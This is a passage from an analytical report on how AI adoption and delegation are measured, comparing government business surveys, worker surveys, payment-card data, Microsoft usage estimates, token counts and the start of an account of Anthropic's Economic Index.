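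The term "superintelligence" is likely to cause confusion. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (*Newsweek*), Giella (2026) notes that it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot could therefore truthfully say that it does not use superintelligence. The reminder in brackets should help if respondents read it.

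The share of firms answering yes hardly changed, going from 24.6% in the last survey about AI to 24.2% and then 25.0% in the first two about SI. It is better to compare each panel with its own answers twelve weeks earlier, before the change. The share rose 2.4 points in the first panel to see the new wording (from 21.8% to 24.2%) and 2.6 points in the next (from 22.4% to 25.0%). In the seven surveys before the change, the twelve-week gain was between 1.7 and 3.2 points, so the new name did not visibly lower the rate.

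More firms seem to be unsure whether they use AI. Allen puts "do not know" answers at about 10–11% in the last four surveys of 2025. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that the share reached 13.9% in the Bureau's data after the rewording. According to the article, nobody has established a link between the increase and the new name.

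The name is a plausible but unproven cause. The examples in the question also changed, from technical terms such as "machine learning" under both earlier wordings to a list that includes marketing, forecasting and pricing. The longer, more familiar examples could prompt some firms to answer yes, which might hide an opposite effect of the name. The Bureau had also switched to a new sample in the summer. As software makers build AI into ordinary programs, a manager may not know whether the firm's accounting package contains it. Only randomly assigning firms to one of the two wordings could separate these explanations.

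Unsure firms lower the headline rate, because the Bureau includes "do not know" answers in the total when it calculates the share saying yes. With 25.0% saying yes and 13.9% unsure, the rate among firms that answered yes or no would be 29.0%. If the share of unsure firms keeps growing, the published rate could stall while adoption continues. A later government could also change the name back, which would cause a third break.

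### Counting firms or counting workers

The figures so far count every firm equally, whether it is a corner shop or a national bank. Weighting firms by employment can give a very different rate. Suppose a town has ten firms, nine with 10 workers each and one with 210, for 300 workers in all. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI. At the large firm, 115 workers use it themselves, and at the small one, 5 do.

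| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of firms use AI? | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| What share of workers are at a firm that uses AI? | 220 of 300 | 73% |
| What share of workers use AI themselves? | 120 of 300 | 40% |

The measures also change by different amounts when a firm gives up AI. If either the small firm or the big firm did so, the share of firms would halve to 10%. The employment-weighted share would fall from 73% to 70% if it were the small firm, and to 3% if it were the big one.

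The United States is like this town. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and 56.2% of employment, while 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees. Weighting by employment is probably better for tracking delegation, since a large bank makes more decisions than a corner shop. But the result then depends heavily on a few firms, and on the one person at each who fills in the form.

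Starting in November 2025, the Bureau asked all six panels extra questions about AI. Bonney and colleagues report that 18% of firms in this supplement used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. The unweighted rate reached 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

### What firms use it for

Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer. The most common was sales and marketing (52% of adopters), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing came last, which helps to explain why so few firms reported using AI when asked about producing goods or services.

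The Bureau asked separately whether workers use AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms said yes, compared with the 18% that reported using it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* concludes that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it, and that the reverse also happens. Among firms whose workers used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), 85% said workers used it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents.

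Two-thirds of the firms (66%) said that AI only augmented their workers' tasks. Among those that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had done so for only a small number. These answers are the survey's closest measure of delegation, and they suggest there was little of it around the start of 2026. But they depend on how firms understand "augment" and "replace". The imaginary lender in year two, when AI drafts every letter and staff check and send them, could say that AI augments the task of corresponding with applicants or that it has replaced the task of drafting. Firms also gave these answers before the growth of the following months. Very few firms reported any effects on employment in the supplement.

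### Why 18%, 41% and 78% can all be true

In late 2025, three American surveys gave very different figures for AI use. BTOS found that 18% of firms used AI. A household survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for work. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

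The figures needn't match because they count different things, as the invented town's 20%, 40% and 73% show. They also cover different technologies, since the household survey covered only generative AI. In the survey of executives, the employment-weighted share for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was 54%, much nearer to the household survey's 41%. One would expect the executives' figure to be higher, because it counts everyone at a firm that uses the technology, including employees who don't use it themselves.

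Allen thinks the most important reason for the gaps is that the surveys count different things, and that weighting probably explains a considerable share of the difference between 18% and 78%. Allen wrote this in early April 2026, weeks before the Bureau released its supplement, which gives an employment-weighted rate of 32%. That rate measures nearly the same thing as the executives' 78%, so weighting explains 14 of the 60 percentage points and the other 46 must have another explanation.

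The 32% also fits badly with the household survey. If 41% of workers use AI for work, at least 41% should work somewhere that uses it. Differences in coverage can explain part of the gap, since BTOS leaves out government, among others. A more likely reason is that the people who fill in the Bureau's form don't count everything their colleagues do. If just one worker in fifty used AI, a firm of 250 would have about a 99% chance of employing at least one user. Nearly every large firm must have had at least one user by the end of 2025, yet only about 30% of them told the Bureau that the business used AI.

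Executives, by contrast, may overstate their firms' use of AI. Allen suggests that senior leaders could feel pressure to report using AI because doing so would look efficient. They may also know of projects that other employees have not heard of. The three figures are therefore compatible as answers to different questions, but the estimated share of workers at firms that use AI could have been almost anything between 32% and 78%, depending on who was asked and how.

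### Asking the executives

The 78% figure comes from a larger project. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text, followed by making images or video and processing data. Executives expected the share to reach 75% within three years.

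The project's main strength is that its respondents are verified. The American and British teams telephone potential members to confirm their position and company before they join the panel, and do not pay them. Paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in one estimate that Yotzov and colleagues cite. The backing of central banks helps with recruitment, and executives who already forecast their sales every month are used to answering carefully. However, executives willing to answer year after year may run better-organized firms than average. The American panel is also skewed towards large firms, and those with 250 or more employees gave 27.4% of its answers on AI.

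More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. An adoption rate of 69% alongside so few hours of use illustrates why a yes-or-no question is a poor measure of how much a firm has delegated to AI. The hours don't measure delegation either, since they cover only the executive's own use, and a firm's software can approve loans without its chief executive using a chatbot.

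Yotzov and colleagues note that published estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. In Britain alone, an official survey found that 9% of firms used AI in 2023, while the Institute of Directors, a members' association, found 49% two years later. Some of the difference is growth, but directors who join an association and answer its questionnaire are not typical of British firms.

### Official surveys in Europe and Canada

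Germany and Finland released their 2026 results in late November. Both used the common EU survey of firms with at least 10 employees, which lists particular technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and counts a firm as using AI if it uses any of them. In Germany, 37% of firms used AI, up from 26% a year earlier (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Finland, the share rose by 17 points to 55% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). Eurostat's figure for the EU as a whole was 20% in 2025.

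German firms may be ahead of American ones in adopting AI, but the reported rates of 37% and 25% aren't comparable enough to show it. The EU survey excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, which in many countries would raise the rate considerably. The same cutoff would make little difference in the United States, because most American firms above it have 10 to 49 employees, and these adopt at about 22–24%, close to the national rate. Differences between the questions could matter more. The EU survey goes through a list of technologies, which may remind firms of uses they wouldn't think of when asked about AI in general, as American firms are. The American question also covers only two weeks.

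Growth within a country is easier to trust, provided that the question stays the same. In a single year, the share of firms using AI rose by 11 percentage points in Germany and 17 in Finland, which is very fast. Among Finnish firms with at least 100 employees, 83% use AI. In Finnish publishing, content production and ICT services, 96% already do, so the share can barely rise further and will show almost nothing about the next decade in the industries where the most delegation is probably happening.

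The British government runs its own survey, which goes into more detail about how firms use AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses, conducted between January and April. The survey covers whether a firm uses AI, what percentage of its staff use it, how often they use it, and what human input or oversight there is. Questions about human input and oversight would be valuable in a long series, but there have been only two rounds so far, the first in early 2025. The sample is also too small to follow small industries closely.

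Statistics Canada has ended its business survey, which shows the risk of relying on any of these programmes for decades. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, September 2026) describes the final results. Planned use of AI had more than doubled since 2024, while 52.7% of businesses still had no plans to use it.

### Do firms know what they will do next?

BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Reliable answers would give early warning of a change in adoption. Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis tested the answers' reliability in a July 2026 working paper, "AI Expectations and Outcomes" (summarized in TechInformed, 2026).

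In the third quarter of 2023, 3.7% of businesses used AI. Businesses expected that share to grow by more than 25% in six months, to roughly 4.6%, but it grew by 14%, to roughly 4.2%. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a time. The two were close by the end of 2025, when over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. Just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The economists say this would fit with firms learning where AI is useful to them, but that they need a longer series to be sure.

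Before the survey question changed in November 2025, about 14% of firms planned to use AI in producing goods or services. The following spring, the Bureau was asking about AI use in any business function, so nobody can check whether those plans came true.

Even when the share of businesses that expect to use AI matches the share that later use it, individual businesses may have predicted poorly. Of 100 businesses, 20 might expect to use AI and 21 might end up using it, with only 12 in both groups. Eight would then have expected to use AI but not done so, and nine would have used it without expecting to. Because each business stays in the sample for a year, the Bureau could check how many followed through, at least among those that keep replying. In finance and professional services, businesses were still underestimating the growth in their own AI use at the end of 2025.

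## Surveys of workers and their hours

Firms often don't know what their staff do with AI, so several surveys ask workers directly. Workers can also report how long they use it. A yes-or-no rate counts an accountant who asked a chatbot one question last month the same as a programmer who works with one all day. The share of working hours spent with AI distinguishes them, so it comes closer to measuring how much work involves AI, although an hour spent with AI is not the same as an hour of work delegated to it. In the United States, that share is still below 10%, far from saturation.

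### The Real-Time Population Survey

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked Americans about generative AI since August 2024 in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey. About 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answer each time, and roughly 3,500 of them have jobs. Respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who signed up online and earn at most a few dollars per survey (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*).

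Such a panel isn't a random sample of the population. The researchers set quotas for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weight the answers to match the government's monthly household survey. People who answer online surveys for money might still use chatbots more than other people do. Reassuringly, the rate of ChatGPT use in the RPS closely matches the rate in a survey that recruits people from randomly chosen addresses, including people without internet access.

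The share of workers who say they use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in August 2024 to 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The survey question sets no time period. Allen notes that in November 2025, 35% of workers had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it daily.

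This series also changed method, but the researchers measured the effect. The survey used to ask people whether they had heard of generative AI, and then asked only those who said yes whether they used it. In August 2025, the researchers randomly gave some respondents the old order and others a new one that asked about use first. Under the old order, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% under the new one. In the appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming suggest that some people denied having heard of it to avoid further questions.

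They then reweighted the 2024 answers, which raised the rates by 5 to 6 percentage points. The correction assumes that the old order missed as many users in 2024 as in 2025, which is plausible because the share who had heard of generative AI under the old order was almost the same in both years. The Census Bureau could have used the same kind of random split for BTOS.

### From users to hours

The share of all working hours that people spend with AI is

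share of all hours = p × s × (hᵤ / h)

where p is the share of workers who use AI, s the share of users' hours that they spend with it, hᵤ the average working week of users and h that of all workers.

Suppose the imaginary lender has ten staff. Four use AI and work 45 hours a week, and the other six work 35 hours, which makes 390 hours in all and 39 on average. The users spend 20% of their time with AI, a total of 36 hours, or 9.2% of all hours worked. Multiplying the share of staff who use AI (40%) by the share of their time they spend with it (20%) gives only 8%, because users work longer than their colleagues. Multiplying that by 45/39, the ratio of users' average hours to the average for all staff, gives the correct 9.2%.

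The RPS records time spent using generative AI in ranges. Users report whether they used it on one workday, several or all of them, and how long they spent "actively using" it on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. Someone who used it for between 15 minutes and an hour on all five workdays spent between 1.25 and 5 hours with it, and the published series uses the midpoint, 3.1 hours. An increase from 20 to 50 minutes a day wouldn't change that person's estimate, but an increase from 50 to 70 minutes would raise it to 12.5 hours.

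When surveys record hours in wide brackets, estimates of the total hours are imprecise even with thousands of respondents. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) estimated that in late 2024, 21.8% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and that they used it for between 6.0% and 24.9% of their working hours. Multiplying these figures gives between 1.3% and 5.4% of all working hours. The range in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* is 1% to 7% after the correction for question order.

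The midpoint has since risen from 4.1% of all hours to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. The post concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but its figures are weak evidence for that. In the latest quarter, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. Ignoring differences in working hours, users therefore spent 16% of their working time with it (6.3% divided by 39.2%). The same calculation for late 2024 gives 15% (4.1% divided by 27%), so nearly all the growth came from a larger share of workers using AI. Earlier users may have increased their use while lighter-using newcomers pulled the average down, but only data that follow the same people over time could show this.

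### Time saved

The RPS also asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work last week without generative AI. This may be a closer measure of delegation than time spent using AI, since it estimates the human work that AI made unnecessary. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the time saved at 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure is about 52 minutes per 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. The saving per user has hardly changed, at about 5.5% of working time.

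These answers are guesses about how the week would have gone without AI. Together, the estimates of time spent and time saved imply that people get 30% more done in an hour with AI, and Bick and colleagues note that several experiments found an average of 27%. This agreement makes the total more believable, though individual answers could still be far off.

The survey's highest answer, "more than 4" hours, is a larger problem for a long series. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults that summer and found that 9% of workers reported saving at least eight hours a week. These workers accounted for more than half of all hours saved. The RPS doesn't distinguish between saving five hours and saving twenty, so it could miss much of the growth among the people who delegate the most to AI.

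The government has also begun to ask workers how much time AI saves them. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, in a March household survey, 31% of these workers said AI had saved them one to two hours and a quarter said less than one hour. The survey covers AI in general, including voice recognition, so its figures don't extend the RPS series.

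### Use by task

Since August 2025, the RPS has shown workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a federal database. Workers select the tasks they do, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls this use widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have a usage rate above 50% among the people who perform them, and no task has a rate above 70%.

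Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. Bick and colleagues find that the task alone explains about 11% of the variation in use, and that adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Among current users, those who started at least six months earlier use AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Early users may be keener, but if people learn to apply AI to more of their work, rates of use for individual tasks could keep rising for years after nearly everyone reports using AI.

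Much of the use is also brief. In March, Ipsos (2026) asked American AI users about the day in the past week when they had used AI most. 62% said they had used it for only one or two quick tasks that day, while 6% said they had relied on it heavily or used it repeatedly all day.

### Gallup and other surveys

The polling company Gallup has the longer record. Its *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* covers 2023 to mid-2025, and Andy Kemp continues the series in *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. Recent rounds have surveyed more than 20,000 employees.

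| | Use AI at least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |

In Gallup's data, the share of users who use AI daily rose from 20% in the second quarter of 2025 to 29% a year later, whereas the RPS shows little change in hours per user. Both findings could be right, because a daily user may ask only one short question a day. In November 2026, Kemp reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that people who use AI often say they now spend less time looking things up and writing, but most say their work is as mentally demanding as before.

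The levels are less certain than the trends. A Federal Reserve household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job in October 2025 (reported in The Washington Times, 2026), while the RPS found 41% a month later. This 16-point gap is larger than the rise in the RPS since August 2024, so combining values from different surveys into one series could easily show a rise or fall in use that never happened. *Who uses generative AI?* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, examines patterns and inequalities in use across the EU.

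### What workers forget, hide or don't notice

Few people time their chatbot use, so their estimates of minutes are rough even for the previous week. Gallup's "a few times a year" option requires respondents to recall a much longer period, and someone who tried AI once or twice last winter could reasonably choose it or not.

Some workers have a reason to hide their use of AI. Allen cites early surveys in which a good deal of AI use happened without management's knowledge or approval. Employees who finish early because of AI may not want to say so, while those whose bosses now expect them to use it may exaggerate. If fewer workers hide their use over the years and more exaggerate it, reported use will rise faster than actual use.

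AI inside ordinary software, by contrast, leads surveys to undercount use. In late 2024, about 16% of RPS respondents said they used generative AI features built into existing products, such as Microsoft Copilot, but that figure includes only people who had noticed the features. A loan officer whose software automatically puts a summary at the top of each application may not think of reading it as using AI, and would struggle to say how many minutes it took.

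### How hours with AI can fall while delegation rises

AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step guidance, pose a more basic problem. The RPS measures time spent actively using AI, so an agent that works all night adds nothing to the total unless someone works alongside it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) describes business use as moving toward such agents.

Suppose that staff at the imaginary lender spend six minutes checking each letter the AI drafts and six considering each of its recommendations. Together they work 1,600 hours a month. In year four, the AI decides the 700 smallest loans and sends those letters without anyone checking them.

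| | Staff hours with AI | Share of staff hours | Loans that AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Year 2 | 100 | 6.3% | 0 |
| Year 3 | 200 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Year 4 | 60 | 3.8% | 700 |

Time spent with AI falls by 70% in the year the lender hands most of its decisions to AI. If the lender then cuts its staff to 1,000 hours a month, the share of work hours spent with AI goes back up to 6%, although nobody is doing anything more with AI. The officers who lost their jobs would no longer appear in the lender's figures.

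Asking about time saved doesn't solve this, because the remaining officers would probably think of the 300 applications they still handle. The other 700 are no longer part of anyone's work. Staff hours per loan would show the change better, but that figure has to come from the lender's records, and it would also fall if ordinary software made the officers faster.

The RPS data don't clearly show this effect among programmers, who adopted agents early. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share of hours assisted by AI in computer and mathematical occupations fell from 11.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 9.7% in the fourth, then rose to 15.1% by the second quarter of 2026. Estimates for single occupations are noisy because the survey has only about 160 workers per quarter in an average occupational group. The share for scientists,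 for example, rose from 3.2% to 12.7% in two quarters, which is more likely to be noise than a real change.

### Asking about delegation itself

Surveys can also measure which tasks people have handed over to AI. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 1,106 American workers whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said it did so for at least one of ten listed tasks. Data analysis was the most common (7.1%), followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and keeping records (5.3%). Ipsos also asked how much workers edit what AI produces, which would help to separate delegation from joint work if later surveys repeated the question.

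This question comes much closer to measuring delegation than a count of hours does, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone being present while the AI works. But it leaves out tasks that respondents used to do themselves, and it gives a task that takes ten minutes a month the same weight as one that took up someone's whole week. It also relies on people remembering how their team worked before. Someone hired in 2040 may never have had a coworker who kept the records, and would then have to answer no about record-keeping even if AI does all of it.

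## Records of payments, tokens and active users

Payment firms, software makers and AI companies collect data on AI use as part of their normal business, so the data don't depend on people remembering or admitting that they used AI. However, each company has data only on its own customers, and it records payments, amounts of text or website visits rather than the tasks people hand to AI.

### The Ramp AI Index

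Ramp, a payment-card company, looks for AI purchases among the card, invoice and bank-transfer payments of more than 85,000 American businesses. Its software reads the supplier's name and the lines on each receipt or bill. A business counts as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product in a given month. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses were adopters, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. The rate ranged from 33.0% in hotels and restaurants to 79.9% in the information sector. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, gives 56.8% for October.

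That is more than twice the BTOS rate of 25.0%, and much of the gap probably arises because the sample includes only Ramp's customers. A firm that runs its expenses through a young software company is likely to be more willing than most to buy AI. When Ramp (2025) launched the index, it called this a fair criticism but replied that its figures also miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. These errors bias the figures in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

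Ramp's sample has nearly tripled from about 30,000 businesses in spring 2025, so some of the rise in AI adoption could come from new customers who differ from the old ones. Ramp could check this by publishing a second series for firms that have been customers throughout.

A payment is also an imperfect sign of use. Ramp wouldn't count the imaginary lender as an adopter if its staff drafted every letter with a free chatbot, but would if it bought a single subscription that nobody opened. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) also raises the possibility of unused subscriptions. If the maker of the lender's accounting software adds AI and raises the price, the bill may still mention only accounting software, and Ramp would miss the change. This last gap is the most worrying for a long series, because adoption could appear to stall as AI becomes a standard part of other products.

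The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now republishes 14 of Ramp's series in FRED, its free database, where anyone can chart them beside official statistics. The series still cover only Ramp's customers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, although the title of the series it charts refers to "Ramp Businesses".

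Ramp's data also has a series break, because Ramp changed how it tracks suppliers. In May 2026, before the change, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reported that 34.4% of Ramp's businesses had paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% had paid OpenAI. The new figures in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* imply about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI in April, which would mean OpenAI was still ahead.

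The same post argues that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%", and that Ramp should therefore focus on how much they spend. At 12 points a year, adoption among Ramp's customers would take another three and a half years to reach 100%, and longer if growth slows as it usually does. Focusing on spending still makes sense, because the adoption rate counts every firm that pays for AI equally. In October the median such firm spent $16.32 per employee, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200.

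### Microsoft's estimates by country

Microsoft estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, for the world as a whole and for individual countries. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. Many Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data, which show what share of their users visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Microsoft multiplies that share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. It then estimates AI use on phones from each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and combines the two:

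share using AI = d + m − d × m

Here d is the share of people who use AI on a computer and m the share who use it on a phone. Subtracting d × m is meant to avoid double-counting people who do both. This is correct only if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone.

Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and 60% of people have a computer. Then d is 18%. If phones carry as much web traffic as computers, m is also 18%, and the formula gives 32.8%. But if the people using AI on their phones are the same ones who use it on their computers, the true share is 18%. Misra and colleagues expect their assumption to cause a slight overestimate, but in this example the error could be almost 15 points.

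Another adjustment makes some countries look more alike than they are. Where unusually few people share their diagnostic data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average. If a country's rate of data sharing is half the average, the two figures get equal weight. For example, if 40% of that country's Windows users visited AI sites and the world average were 20%, Microsoft would use 30%. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the measure leaves out AI built into other software.

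According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. Microsoft's figures for the second quarter, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), were 18.8% for the world, 33.0% for the United States, 28.8% for the richer countries of the "Global North" and 16.2% for the "Global South".

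Microsoft's figure for the United States, 33.0%, looks low beside the RPS, in which 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026. About 70% of RPS respondents have jobs, so roughly 32% of working-age Americans would be using it for work. That would leave about 1% who use AI only at home or for their studies, which is hard to believe. The RPS question has no time limit, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Microsoft's figures are probably more reliable for growth within a country than for the level of use, at least while people keep using AI through websites that Microsoft can recognize.

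### Revenue and tokens

Payments can also show how much firms spend on AI. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. In a sample the size of Ramp's, that 1% is fewer than a thousand companies, largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Total spending therefore mostly reflects what these companies spend, and could double even if the typical firm spent no more than before.

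*Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) uses payments received through the payments company Stripe by nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product depends on AI. The index rose 103% in the year to 8 November 2026, while a version that follows the median business rose 41%. Growth may be slowing, since the annual pace over the last 13 weeks was about 80%, down from 140% a few months before.

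The Stripe index indicates growth among AI companies but doesn't give a total for the industry. No business may make up more than 5% of it, and it misses payments that go through other processors. Ordinary companies that add an AI feature generally don't qualify. Adding up AI companies' revenue would also count some money twice. If a lender pays $100 for AI loan software and the software's maker pays OpenAI $60 of that, the two companies' revenue comes to $160, though the lender spent only $100.

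Tokens are closer to a physical quantity than payments are. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that an AI model reads or writes as a unit. The investment firm BOND cites OpenAI's estimate that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Suppliers keep precise counts because they usually charge software developers by the token. Ramp publishes token totals for customers who use its tool for managing these costs. In the week ending 23 October, these customers used 37.1% more tokens than four weeks earlier but spent 8.9% more. Ramp warns that this group isn't representative of AI spending across all its customers.

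### The price problem

Token use grew about four times as fast as spending because the price fell:

spending = price × quantity

Over four weeks, spending rose 8.9% and quantity rose 37.1%, so the average price fell 21% (1.089 / 1.371 = 0.79).

The price of a token isn't adjusted for quality, and a token from a 2026 model can be worth far more than one from a 2024 model. Epoch AI tries to hold quality fixed by tracking the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), it estimates that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the lender doubles its spending on AI from $200 to $400 a month over a year, it could buy 2 × 13 = 26 times as much AI work of the original quality. Even if it cut its spending by 90%, it could buy 30% more than before. AI use can therefore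 grow fast while AI companies' revenue is flat or falling.

However, the lender may prefer to use a better model and get about as many letters as before for its money, but better written. Many buyers seem to make this choice, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models took 69.5% of token spending in October. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, partly because the models were larger, even though a given level of performance had become much cheaper. The figure of 26 is therefore better read as how much more the money could buy than as an estimate of how much use has grown.

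The size of the adjustment also depends heavily on the benchmark. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. If spending doubled over a year, it could then buy 18 to 1,800 times as much. Even small differences compound. Two series adjusted for annual price falls of 9-fold and 13-fold would differ by a factor of more than six after five years and almost 40 after ten. A price-adjusted series kept for decades would therefore mostly reflect the choice of benchmark.

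### Why tokens don't count tasks

Even with a perfect price adjustment, spending would not measure delegation, because the amount of text an AI produces has little to do with how much someone has delegated to it. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which raises the number of tokens per task. Suppose the lender's letters are 300 words, or about 400 tokens, and a newer model writes 3,600 tokens of reasoning before each one. The table uses Ramp's October price for OpenAI and Anthropic models, 56 cents per million tokens, and ignores the cost of reading the applications.

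| What the AI does in a month | Tokens written | Cost | Loans that AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model drafts 1,000 letters | 400,000 | 22 cents | 0 |
| Newer model drafts the same letters | 4,000,000 | $2.24 | 0 |
| Either model answers "yes" or "no" on 700 loans | about 700 | 0.04 cents | 700 |

When the lender changes models, tokens and spending rise tenfold without any change in what its staff have delegated. Handing over the 700 decisions adds almost nothing to either. Reading the applications would cost more, but the software also reads them in year three, when it only makes recommendations. Whether the software recommends or decides depends on what the lender does with its answer, which the bill doesn't show.

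The mismatch is probably just as large outside the loan office. One agent may use millions of tokens overnight failing to fix a bug, while another accepts a supplier's contract with one word. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so token totals mainly reflect programming and provide very little information about courts or ministries, where a few words can matter much more.

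### Token use on Sundays

The timing of token use might be more informative than the total. Stevens (2026) argues in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses would use AI more evenly through the week if agents were working around the clock without human direction. If use were perfectly even, 14.3% would fall on Sundays. The actual Sunday share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card transactions (6.5%). Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

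This is decent evidence that agents running day and night don't yet dominate business use. The number of such agents could still be growing, even though Sunday's share of use fell. If total use tripled over the period, Sunday use would have nearly doubled.

The evidence on supervision is weaker, because delegated work can also follow office hours. If most people apply for loans on weekdays, software that decides on applications without human review will also be busiest on weekdays. The same goes for chatbots that answer a business's customers. Kharazian thinks such chatbots may explain why customer service departments' share of the spending that Ramp can classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. To tell supervised use from delegated work, Ramp would need to know whether a person or a program sent each request, and whether anyone checked the answer before it took effect.

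## Classified logs of conversations with AI systems

AI companies can measure delegation more closely than payment firms can, because they hold the text of users' requests. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) noted that only AI providers can directly see what people do with these tools. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published some of this data in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its AI system, Claude. The Index estimates how often users hand over a whole task, which makes it the closest thing yet to a regularly updated measure of delegation.

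### How the Index works

In each round from August 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, its chat product, and took another million records from its API, the programming interface companies use to build Claude into their own software. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the chat sample leaves out conversations flagged as possible abuse. Heavy users count for more because they have more conversations to sample, although earlier tests suggested that sampling by user would give similar results.

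A Claude model, not staff, reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it. Anthropic publishes only totals and withholds the number for any group of fewer than 15 conversations.

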